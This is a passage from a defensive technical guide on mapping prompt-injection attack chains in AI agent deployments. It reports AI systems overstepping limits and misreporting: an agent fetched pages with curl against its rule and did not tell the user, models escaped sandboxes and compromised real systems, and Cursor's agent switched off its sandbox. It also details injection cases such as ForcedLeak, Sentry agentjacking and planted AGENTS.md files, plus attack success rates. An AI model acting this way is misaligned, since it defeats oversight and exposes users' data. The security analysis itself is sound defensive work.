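MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. It also flagged 424 of 15,452 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of the flagged servers. The other flagged servers, about four in five, had no confirmed vulnerability, so someone has to review the results before changing any labels.

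*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the suspected flaws. It first uses CodeQL with custom rules to trace values from tool arguments to dangerous functions. A second pass identifies the tool that contains each flaw, because the standard results give only a file and line number. VIPER-MCP then starts the server, has a language model write requests intended to trigger the flaw, and checks whether the attacker's value reaches the dangerous function. If it doesn't, VIPER-MCP revises the request and tries again.

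The program looks for three kinds of flaw, each of which can add a capability that the tool's description doesn't mention:

| Flaw | Example of an affected tool | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | `computer_write_file` in Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer | The ability to run commands |
| Path traversal | `read_docx` in PromptX | Access to files outside the intended folder |
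| Server-side request forgery | `google_search` in Google-Research-MCP | Requests to addresses the attacker chooses, possibly on an internal network |

The Bytebot tool is supposed to write a file, but it puts the file's path into a command that it runs with administrator rights. An attacker who controls the path can run other commands with the same rights inside Bytebot's container. A scanner that read only the tool's description would label it as changing state, but the tool also needs the label for running code in the chain search.

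Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. By the time they published, 67 had received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known flaws. The team also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers in which experts had found no such flaws:

| Scanner | Main evidence | Safe servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
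|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Source code and confirmed tests | 0% | 7.7% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probing the running server | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and server metadata | 24.6% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it was used to discover the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The team attributes all ten misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't check for, so they must have been among the other 63 servers. Its miss rate on those was about 16%, still far lower than the other scanners' overall miss rates.

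Cisco's scanner flagged some servers because their tools were powerful, and the team counted this as a false alarm if the code had no flaw. VIPER-MCP deliberately excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. But for a blast radius estimate, a tool that runs commands by design is at least as important as one that does so by mistake. A clean result from VIPER-MCP is therefore not evidence that a server is harmless.

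A confirmed flaw may also be hard to reach through a particular agent. In one of the team's cases, the model kept replacing a suspicious argument with an ordinary one, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to confirm the flaw. The tests also let the attacker write directly to the agent, which is easier than hiding instructions in a page the agent might read. The analyst should still add the capability to the graph, since the server allows it.

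VIPER-MCP averaged about 15 minutes per server in a sample of 500, so an operator could check a dozen servers in about three hours. The code analysis alone took about 83 seconds per server.

### When the code is unavailable or incomplete

AgentFlow covers only Python programs built with the five frameworks it supports. Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, as well as low-code agents that people assemble on platforms such as Dify. The code for these products may be closed, and even public code doesn't show what a particular user has connected. For example, two people can run the same version of OpenClaw, whose code is public, with different tools and credentials. The analyst therefore has to rely mainly on settings and tool lists, but can still examine the code of any open-source servers the agent uses.

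Many remote MCP servers come with no code to read. Even when a vendor publishes its code, the analyst usually can't confirm that the remote server runs the same version.

Source code can show the analyst the tools, handoffs, shared memory and approval rules of an agent that has no useful settings file. The analyst can also use it to correct labels that came from inaccurate descriptions. But the code doesn't fully describe the deployment. AgentSecGraph, the code analyser in Cui (2026), *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, doesn't infer which account an agent runs under or its run-time permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* suggests filling such gaps by recording tool arguments, memory writes and permission decisions during representative runs. Before deployment, the analyst can get much of this information from the credential checks and sandbox rules in the inventory, and should combine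 it with the links from the code in a single graph.

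## Which controls break a chain, and which only make it less likely?

A guard is a control on one step of a chain, such as an approval prompt, an allow-list or a sandbox. Some guards remove an edge from the graph, so the agent can't take that step even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. Others leave the step possible and only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. A scanner that treats the second kind like the first will delete chains an attacker could still use.

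### How to record each guard

To classify a control, the analyst assumes the attacker has fully taken over the model and checks whether the step could still happen. If Dana revokes her GitHub token, no hidden instruction can make that token open a private repository. But if she only tells the agent to stay out of private repositories, the token still works, so the edge remains.

| Guard | Effect on the graph | What to record |
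|---|---|---|
| Revoked credential | Deletes the edges to whatever it opened | Proof that it no longer works |
| No network access | Deletes the outbound edges of the programs it covers | Which programs it covers |
| Separate agents with no handoff or shared store | Deletes the edges between their contexts | Every store that either agent can reach |
| Narrower credential | Shrinks an edge | The records and actions that remain |
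| Allow-list of destinations | Leaves one outbound edge for each permitted destination | Who can read data sent there |
| Human approval | Keeps the edge | What the person sees and what one approval covers |
| Injection filter or model training | Keeps the edge | The model, the test, the attacker and the date |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an agent that broke a rule in its instructions with no attacker involved. The rule told it not to fetch web pages with command-line programs, but when its approved fetching tool couldn't open a site, the agent opened it with `curl` and didn't tell the user. A scan should treat such a rule as more text in the context, and keep the outbound edge for as long as the agent can run commands with network access.

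Enforced guards can also fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A scanner should therefore record each edge it deletes and the guard that justified the deletion, so that the analyst can restore the edge if the guard turns out to be flawed.

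### Withdrawing a tool during a session

Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to lose a tool partway through a session, but the timing matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted content. A trusted program called a monitor allows or denies each tool call, and the attacker chooses when the model obeys a hidden instruction. Dongol counts an agent as secure if an injection reveals nothing to the attacker beyond what the same agent could reveal with a model that ignores injections.

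Suppose such an agent can send messages, and its task is to read an outsider's email and then a secret. Dongol compares three times at which the agent could lose its sending tool:

| When the agent loses the tool | Can an injection leak private data? |
|---|---|
| After it reads the email and the secret | Yes, the model can send the secret first |
| After the email but before the secret | Yes, the model can send private data already in its memory |
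| Before the email | No |

Dongol proves a general version of the last result with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call.

The proof doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, like the one in the GitHub exploit, or attacks that do damage without leaking data. But once the host withdraws a tool and refuses to run it, no model can use it, so a scanner can delete the tool's edges from the rest of the session, provided that nothing in the configuration can restore the tool.

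### Controls in the operating system

If an agent can run commands, a control inside its application may be easy to bypass. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application can inspect a command before it starts, but can't monitor or control what the resulting program does. For example, if an agent may run a project's test script but not upload files, an attacker could get it to add an upload to the script, and the files would be uploaded when the agent runs the tests. A control in the operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS, covers every program in the sandbox, however it started.

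NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the workspace, which is the folder for the current project.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The network control has to include DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends limiting these lookups to trusted servers. The second control stops attacks like the `.bashrc` attack Zhao and colleagues described.

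The third control protects the other guards. Configuration files can contain the lists of permitted commands and the launch commands for MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. If the agent can edit these files, an attacker may be able to switch off any guard defined in them, so the scanner shouldn't delete an edge because of such a guard.

NVIDIA lists blocking reads outside the workspace as recommended rather than mandatory, but this control matters a great deal for a blast radius estimate because it determines whether the agent can reach the credentials in a home folder like Dana's. NVIDIA also recommends putting MCP servers, such as Dana's file server, and their start-up scripts inside the sandbox.

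Another recommendation, secret injection, prevents the agent from seeing credentials. In one common arrangement, a separate program adds the token to each request after it leaves the agent. An attacker then can't get the agent to copy the token into a pull request, take it from there, and use it from another machine. The scanner therefore deletes the edge from the token to the context, but it keeps the edges from the tools to the repositories because the agent can still use the token through its tools.

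NVIDIA's scheme also lets users approve some blocked actions case by case, but the company sets other prohibitions that no user can override. Only those prohibitions justify deleting an edge.

### Allow-lists and the ForcedLeak attack

A network allow-list removes the edges to every destination that isn't on it, but a permitted destination may still lead to an attacker. This happened in ForcedLeak, Noma Security's 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent.

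Salesforce already restricted where the agent could send data. According to Dataconomy (2025), Salesforce's security policy allowed several domains, including one whose registration had expired. An attacker could buy that domain and receive whatever the agent sent there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the domain would have been cheap and that the data at risk included customer contacts, details of pending sales and internal communications.

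Nudge Security dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and Salesforce's fix to 8 September. Salesforce took back the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The fix is itself an allow-list, so it protects customers only while Salesforce controls every domain on it.

A scanner that found only approved domains in Salesforce's policy might have ruled out the chain. To catch the problem, it would have needed to look up who owned each domain, and to repeat the check regularly because registrations expire. Checking ownership would not have caught the GitHub exploit, in which the agent leaked private data by publishing it in a public repository on GitHub's own domain. For each permitted destination, the analyst should record who owns it and whether an outsider could read what the agent sends there.

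### What an approval covers

Human approval does not break a chain, because a person may approve a harmful call. NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk from coding agents, but warns that frequent prompts can lead users to approve actions out of habit without reviewing them. It does not give a measured rate for this. Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics on how many people let the agent approve its own actions, but these don't measure how carefully everyone else reads the prompts.

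Even a careful user can judge only what the approval prompt displays. If it shows only the tool name `reply_to_ticket`, an ordinary reply looks the same as one containing hundreds of customer records. Showing the full arguments helps, but a stolen token in a long web address may look like any other string, and a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script contains.

The scope of the approval matters too. In Dongol's example, a user, Alice, approves replies to her email. In one version, her approval lets the agent use the sending tool once, with any content. After she approves a reply but before the agent sends it, the model follows instructions in an attacker's email and sends the attacker her private data. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's real reply.

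In the other version, Alice approves the exact content of the reply, and the monitor blocks anything else. One small leak remains when the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply. The injected message then goes out slightly early, and an attacker who can measure the timing learns that the two match. Dongol's model treats Alice's approval as trustworthy, so this result doesn't address habituation.

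Many products offer much broader approvals than either version. A user who clicks "Always Allow" approves a whole class of future calls after seeing one of them. NVIDIA considers this inadequate for actions that break the sandbox's rules, and asks for a new approval each time. A scanner should not count a standing approval as a guard.

### How well models resist injection

Some models have become much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports 6.0% after 100 attempts when the model reasons at length before answering, and 4.8% when it doesn't. Gray Swan ran this test too, but may have used different attacks than it did on Opus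 4.5. The attacks on Opus 4.7 came from a collection that had already worked on several models, so they weren't adapted to it.

Secondary accounts put Opus 4.7's rate for a single attempt at about 0.1%. If 100 attempts at that rate were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured rates are lower, but rounding could explain most of the difference. A figure of 0.1% could stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and 100 independent attempts at 0.05% would give 4.9%. Other tests show more clearly that attempts aren't independent:

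| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, coding attacks | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60% |
| Opus 5, coding attacks, July 2026 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

For the coding tests, the last column is the share of 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while in others all 200 attempts failed. An operator can't tell from the average which group a particular agent belongs to. A low success rate per attempt also offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying, for example by filing more support tickets.

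The rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. According to Dongol, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapted attacks broke twelve defences, including spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text.

Tests since then have followed the same pattern. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, although attackers who worked through its graphical interface eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger coding attacker on Opus 4.6 and older models, and this attacker succeeded in 60% of the scenarios with Opus 4.7. Opus 5 did much better against it in July. By September, Gray Swan had trained another attacker for longer and on more varied attacks:

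| Coding test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, with probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Probes are detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. They blocked most of the stronger attacker's attempts, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

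The two results for the earlier attacker differ partly because the September test included fallbacks. When a safety classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in that test. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The inventory should therefore include any fallback models, because the weakest of them may process the attacker's text.

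Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's conditions "highly permissive". The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt, so the 91% figure doesn't predict the success rate in ordinary use. But an analyst who deleted a chain in July because only 0.56% of attempts succeeded would have deleted one that a better-trained attacker could follow almost every time, with the agent's permissions unchanged.

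The results for web browsing are more encouraging, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. However, professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what they could achieve by targeting Opus 5 directly. Even for similar attacks, zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a vulnerability rate of up to about 2.3%.

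Results also vary widely between developers. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. A scanner that deleted chains because the model resisted injection would have to restore them whenever the operator switched to a weaker model.

### The cost of separation

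Strict separation would stop many useful agents from doing their jobs, because they need the combination of abilities that makes them dangerous. The support agent, for example, has to read tickets, look up customers and send replies. Dongol acknowledges the same problem. An agent that loses its sending tool before it reads an email can't reply. The security proof still holds in that case, and it would also hold for a monitor that denied every call, so the operator has to check separately that the agent can still complete its tasks.

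Scoped credentials can preserve much of this usefulness. When a customer files a ticket, an ordinary program could issue a temporary credential that opens only that customer's record, and the reply tool could be limited to messaging that customer. The model could not set or change either restriction. An attacker who filed a ticket might still hijack the agent, but could get only their own record instead of all 40,000.

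One of Dongol's examples supports this approach. An agent is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, so an attacker who extracts the calendar by injection gains nothing they couldn't have got by requesting a meeting. But if the agent also holds a password reset code, an injection could extract that too. Similarly, the scoped support agent is safe only if its context and tools give it no other private data. It would have to lose `read_file`, or at least access to the home directory containing the cloud key, and start each ticket without memories of other customers.

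The agent's `fetch_url` tool would remain a problem. A genuine customer might link to a page that an attacker controls, and instructions on that page could get the agent to send the customer's record to the attacker in a web address. The chain would stay in the graph but expose only one record per ticket. The operator could break it by removing `fetch_url`.

Some tasks don't fit such narrow limits. An agent that looks for patterns in complaints needs to read many customers' records at once. It could do this without an outbound tool and leave its findings for staff, but it couldn't contact the customers itself. Neither Dongol nor NVIDIA measured how much work agents can still do under restrictions like these, so an operator has to test them on the agent's actual tasks.

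## What does a finding prove, and what does an empty report leave open?

A reported chain shows that the configuration permits every step between an outsider's text and harm, as long as the scanner's labels and links are correct. It doesn't show that a model will take those steps. A report that lists no chains rules them out only if several conditions hold, and one overlooked tool or later change can make it wrong.

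### The logic of a scan

Let *R* be the set of steps the deployed agent could take if its model followed all of an attacker's instructions, and let *S* be the set of steps in the scanner's graph. If the graph is a true over-approximation, it includes every real step:

*R* ⊆ *S*

A chain is a sequence of steps, so every chain in *R* is then also in *S*. If a complete search of *S* finds no chain, *R* has none either, regardless of the model or the wording of the attack.

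But *S* may contain steps that *R* lacks, so a reported chain may not work. In the customer-support agent, for example, `query_crm` might return only an error because the agent's account has no access to the customer table. Such false steps are common. Zhao and colleagues confirmed only 19% of the tools they had flagged, and reviewers judged 73 of 100 AgentFlow findings to be real. Even if every step works, the model may ignore the attacker's text. The finding then means that only the model's refusal prevents the harm.

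### From a dangerous operation to a vulnerability

In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Cui measured how much evidence a code analyser can add to a list of dangerous operations. AgentSecGraph searched 67 repositories of agent software for operations such as running a command, opening a file or contacting a network address, and found 23,866 candidates in 65 of the repositories.

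A candidate is only a place to start looking. Cui gives the example of three tools that contain the same operation for running a command. In the first, the agent supplies the command. The second also accepts a value from the agent, but the code replaces it with a fixed command before running anything. In the third, the agent supplies the command and the code checks it against an allow-list. A search for the operation alone would treat all three alike.

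AgentSecGraph builds a small graph around each candidate to distinguish such cases. It found a dependency, Cui's term for a path from a possible input source to the operation, for 9,821 candidates (41.15%). It found a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88%).

Most links in these graphs have names beginning with "may". A `may_data_depend_on` link means the code contains evidence that an input could influence the operation, and a `may_guard` link means the code contains something that looks like a control. Neither proves that an attacker could use the path or that the control would stop an attack.

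A missing link proves even less. AgentSecGraph follows values mainly within local code. It found a dependency for 84.14% of operations that write files, but for only 11.28% of calls to external tools and 1.87% of operations that control a browser. Cui warns against treating these differences as differences in risk. A scanner that kept only the recovered links would lose many of the tool calls that a chain search depends on.

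Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, the operation worked, but Cui did not count it as a vulnerability because of protections or limits on its use.

The rate of one vulnerability in 22 cases can't be applied to all 23,866 candidates, because the 22 weren't a random sample. Cui chose them for targeted reproduction, and five language models had helped decide which candidates to inspect first. Operations that were easy to reproduce may also differ from those that weren't.

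The 20 guarded behaviours may also matter more for estimating a blast radius than for counting vulnerabilities. Cui's reasons for not calling a behaviour a vulnerability include fixed arguments, sandboxes, and assumptions about deployment and intended use. A fixed argument stays fixed even if an attacker takes over the model, but a tool's intended use does not restrict what a hijacked agent does with it.

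### Five conditions for trusting an empty report

An empty report proves that no chain exists only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The inventory includes everything the agent can use and every place an attacker's text can enter.
2. The labels and links over-approximate, so the scanner includes a capability or connection whenever it is unsure.
3. Something outside the model enforces every limit that the scanner used to delete an edge.
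4. No flaw in the software lets a program reach further than its settings allow.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since the scan.

If an agent fails one of the conditions, an empty report no longer proves that it has no chains, though it may still have none. Researchers have found failures of all five conditions in practice.

### When the inventory is incomplete

Some files start programs even though they don't look like part of an agent's configuration. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes an example that the company Manifold Security found in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. A project's `.git/config` file can name programs for Git to run, so if a coding agent calls Git in the background to learn about the project, Git may start an attacker's program.

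The attacker has to deliver the project as a folder that already contains `.git/config`, for example in a .zip archive or on a shared drive. An inventory of MCP servers, tools and skills would not list the program. Manifold Security recommends inspecting `.git/config` before running an agent on such a folder.

A malware scan may not fill the gap. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json` file in a project's `.cursor` folder that led to an attacker's code being downloaded and run. Security engines failed to detect it for several days after its first submission to VirusTotal, which checks files with many scanners.

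In other attacks, the harmful code isn't on the machine when the scan runs. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which a repository contained ordinary setup instructions and a Python package designed to fail on first use. The error message directed the user to an initialisation command, which fetched text from a DNS record the attacker controlled and ran it. This gave the attacker remote control with the developer's privileges.

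Nobody could find the final commands by reading the repository, but a configuration scan can cover the attack if it keeps all the links from the agent's command tool. A scanner that removed some of those links because the repository's scripts looked harmless would miss the attack.

### When labels or links are too narrow

An analyst may also list a tool correctly but underestimate how many people can write to its data. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications, may look like an internal source. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the company Tenet Security found that outsiders can plant instructions there. Websites send reports to Sentry with a key visible in the code that a visitor's browser downloads. An attacker can copy the key and submit a false error report containing instructions formatted like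 Sentry's own advice.

When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and may run the attacker's code. Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it has an interest in the result. For a scan, the route matters more than the exact rate. If the scanner labels the Sentry tool only as a source of private data, it won't find a chain from Sentry to the agent's command tool.

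Missing links cause the same problem. *MCP Pitfall Lab* divides developers' mistakes into six kinds and uses tool descriptions, schemas and related records to detect four of them, with an F1 score of 0.727. The other two are passing outside text from one tool to another and letting text in an image influence a later tool call. Establishing that these flows had occurred required logs from running agents.

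A graph that includes only the flows logged during recorded runs would miss other combinations an attacker could use. An over-approximation instead links every tool result to every tool the agent can call next, and it has to treat images as carefully as text.

### When a limit is not enforced

An environment described as isolated may not be. Anthropic disclosed that its evaluation prompts told models they had no internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). But according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, and three models compromised systems at three real organisations.

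A limit can also be real but easy for the agent to remove. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports a test by Forever Security in which a web page contained a hidden command for Cursor's agent. The user had to approve the command with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked it, the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. A scanner that deleted edges because the sandbox was on would have been wrong while the agent could turn it off.

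An analyst can check both kinds of limit directly. To test a network block, for example, the analyst can run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server the analyst controls. The test should use the same account and settings as the agent and cover any MCP servers that start separately.

### When a software flaw extends the agent's reach

Forever Security's research on built-in browsers also shows how a limit can fail without anyone changing a setting. VS Code and Claude Desktop restrict a page opened from a project to the files in that project. The restriction didn't cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start, so a worker could read any file on the machine. Codex's browser had no folder restriction.

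An attacker could exploit this with a project whose instructions got the assistant to offer the developer a link to a file. One click on the link was enough for the page to search the disk and send out what it found. On Forever Security's own machine, it collected SSH keys, package registry tokens and files containing other secrets. Help Net Security reported that Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

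Anthropic and Microsoft declined the firm's reports because a developer must first mark the project as trusted. Gal Weizman, one of the researchers, replied that everyone accepts this prompt because a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted project. Regardless of who is responsible, a scanner that relied on the folder restriction would have reported that the page could reach only one project, when it could read the whole disk.

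Other flaws bypass approval. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found a way for a project's `.mcp.json` file to start a malicious MCP server without showing the user a warning. The developers have fixed the flaw. Check Point also found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, though ETN doesn't say how many of them would extend an agent's reach.

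No scan can rule out undiscovered flaws, but an analyst can test how much an empty report depends on any one guard by restoring the edges that guard removed and searching again. If a chain to the company's cloud keys now appears, a single flaw in that guard could expose the keys. If no chain appears, another enforced limit also blocks every route.

### When the configuration changes after the scan

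A scan describes an agent at one moment, but parts of the agent can change later without its owner changing anything. Dana's settings file doesn't specify versions for her local servers, so the next time they start, they might load a release that adds a tool or sends data to a new address, even though the file is the same.

The operator of a remote server can also change its tools after a user approves them, for example by replacing a harmless description with a malicious one a week later. Settings can change after approval too. Forkast describes a flaw in Cursor called MCPoison, in which attackers added a harmless server configuration to a project, waited for the user to approve it, and then replaced it with a malicious one.

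Installing a package can also change the agent. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious npm packages that added start-up hooks to Claude Code. A hook is a command that runs at a set point in a session, and these ran whenever the user reopened an affected project.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with a malicious code library. During the build, the library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and, if so, wrote a new `AGENTS.md` file, which Codex treats as project instructions. The file contained orders to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little risk beyond that of the compromised library, which can already run code. OpenAI may be right about the damage, but an inventory made before the build would not include the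 instruction file.

### How a planted file registered an attacker's server

The case that Forever Security reported in October 2026 is more serious because the agent changed its own configuration. It began with the malicious `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but this protection doesn't apply to an instruction file because it is plain text.

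The researchers ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. When they opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it a task, it first changed its settings. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Codex added a server called "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which applies to the whole machine. Every later session loaded the attacker's server, whichever project the user opened.

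According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that only opened a calculator. Claude Code was harder to fool, but in about half of the attempts a different file got it to send its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The requests contained the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

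Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that nobody has independently checked Forever Security's figures. The firm also doesn't know how the file reached the customer's machine, though its researchers showed that a web page could have put it there.

A scan run the day before such an attack would not have listed the "project tools" server, but it could still have found the chain, because Codex could edit the file that determines which servers start. If an agent can write to its own settings, the scanner should assume that an attacker can add any server to them. An empty report that ignored this would have been wrong even before the attack.

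### Detecting changes

The analyst can check whether a report is still valid by saving the state of each part of the inventory and comparing it later. A checksum is enough for a file, because it changes whenever the contents do.

| What may change | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Settings, hooks and instruction files | Compare checksums before each session |
| Local server packages | Fix the exact version and compare checksums |
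| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | Retrieve the list at each connection and compare it |
| Permissions of an account or token | Query the issuing service again |
| Owners of permitted domains | Check the registrations regularly |
| Code on a remote server | Usually impossible from outside |

NVIDIA recommends fixing exact versions of dependencies and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. The check for changes has to run outside the agent, since an agent that can edit its settings may also be able to edit the saved checksums used for comparison. For a remote server, a matching tool list shows only that the server lists the same tools. The operator may have changed what those tools do, so the graph should keep every capability that the server could plausibly have.

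A second scan can also give different results because the scanner has changed. Cui found 531 candidate operations in five repositories with an early version of AgentSecGraph and 508 in the same code with a later version, which filtered candidates differently. The analyst should therefore save the scanner's version and rules with the results, and rerun the old version if a chain disappears without an obvious reason.

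### How scanning compares with attack testing

In attack testing, by contrast, a successful attack proves that a chain exists in the tested setup, but a failed attack shows only that the model did not follow those particular instructions on that occasion.

A successful attack counts as proof only if the tester checks what the agent did, since the agent's own account may be wrong. *MCP Pitfall Lab* counts an attack as successful only if private data reaches a place the attacker controls, or if the agent takes a high-impact action with a target the attacker chose. It also requires the tool-call log to link the result to the attacker's input.

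In 2,579 completed runs with four models in email, document and cryptocurrency workflows, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 38.7% for instructions hidden in images, 34.5% for malicious servers and 22.6% for altered tool descriptions. About two-thirds of the attacks failed even though the scenarios were built around known developer mistakes. A tester who saw one attack fail could easily have concluded that a vulnerable workflow was safe.

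The two methods therefore answer different questions:

| Result | Scan | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The configuration appears to permit a chain | The agent followed a chain |
| Negative | No chain exists if all five conditions hold | The attacks tried did not work |

### Using a scan to direct attack tests

A list of chains shows testers where to place their instructions and what to look for afterwards. In the support agent, one chain leads from `read_ticket` through `query_crm` to `reply_to_ticket`. A tester could examine it in this order:

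1. Add a fake customer record that contains a unique code.
2. File a ticket from an outside address that the tester controls.
3. Have an ordinary script call the three tools in order, with the agent's own account and guards, and try to send the code to that address.
4. Put instructions to do the same in a new ticket and let the model process it.

The third step uses a script in place of the model to test whether the tools, credentials and guards permit the chain. The fourth step tests whether this model follows these instructions. If testers skip the script and an attack fails, they can't tell whether an enforced guard stopped it or the model happened to refuse.

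| Script | Model | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Code arrives | Code arrives | The chain is real, and this model followed it |
| Code arrives | Code doesn't arrive | The chain is real, but these instructions failed |
| Code doesn't arrive | Code doesn't arrive | A step may be blocked, so the tester has to find out which and why |
| Code doesn't arrive | Code arrives | The agent used a route that the script didn't |

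In the third row, the analyst can remove the chain only if an enforced limit blocked it. If the script failed for another reason, such as an expired test password, the chain may still work in the live system.

Script tests also take less effort than testing every chain would. An agent with ten input tools, ten sensitive-data tools and ten outbound tools has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains. Because the context connects all of these tools, the tester can first check each tool's role separately, which takes 30 tests. Whole-chain tests are still necessary where one step restricts another, as when `reply_to_ticket` can write only to the person who filed the ticket.

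Attack tests can also expose mistakes in the scan. The tester should record every tool call, program start, file access and network connection during the tests and compare them with the graph. If the agent does something with no matching edge, then *R* is not a subset of *S*, and the scanner's empty reports prove nothing until the analyst finds the cause. Even a failed attack can reveal this, such as when the model refuses the attacker's instructions but a background call to Git starts a program missing from the inventory.

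## How should the chains be ranked?

An agent with ten input tools, ten sensitive-data tools and ten outbound tools has 1,000 chains, and each further outbound tool adds 100. Sorting them by severity doesn't help much. If one database is the most valuable thing the agent can read, the first 100 entries all describe its theft, each using a different pair of input and outbound tools. The analyst should therefore group the chains before ranking them.

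### Grouping chains

Grouping by asset shows what the company could lose. The 1,000 chains become ten groups, or fewer if several tools read the same data. The customer-support agent's eight chains become two:

| Asset | Chains | Tool they share |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 customer records | 4 | `query_crm` |
| Home directory, and the backups its cloud key opens | 4 | `read_file` |

Grouping the chains by tool shows where a fix would have the most effect. `fetch_url` appears in six of the eight chains because it can both bring in an attacker's text and send data out. The other four tools each appear in four chains.

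Grouping by asset also prevents double counting. An attacker who has already received the customer records in a reply gains nothing by sending them out again in a web address, so the four chains that reach the records represent one possible loss.

### Expected loss

The usual way to compare risks is to multiply how likely each one is by how much harm it would do. For a prompt injection over a fixed period, such as a year, the likelihood has three parts:

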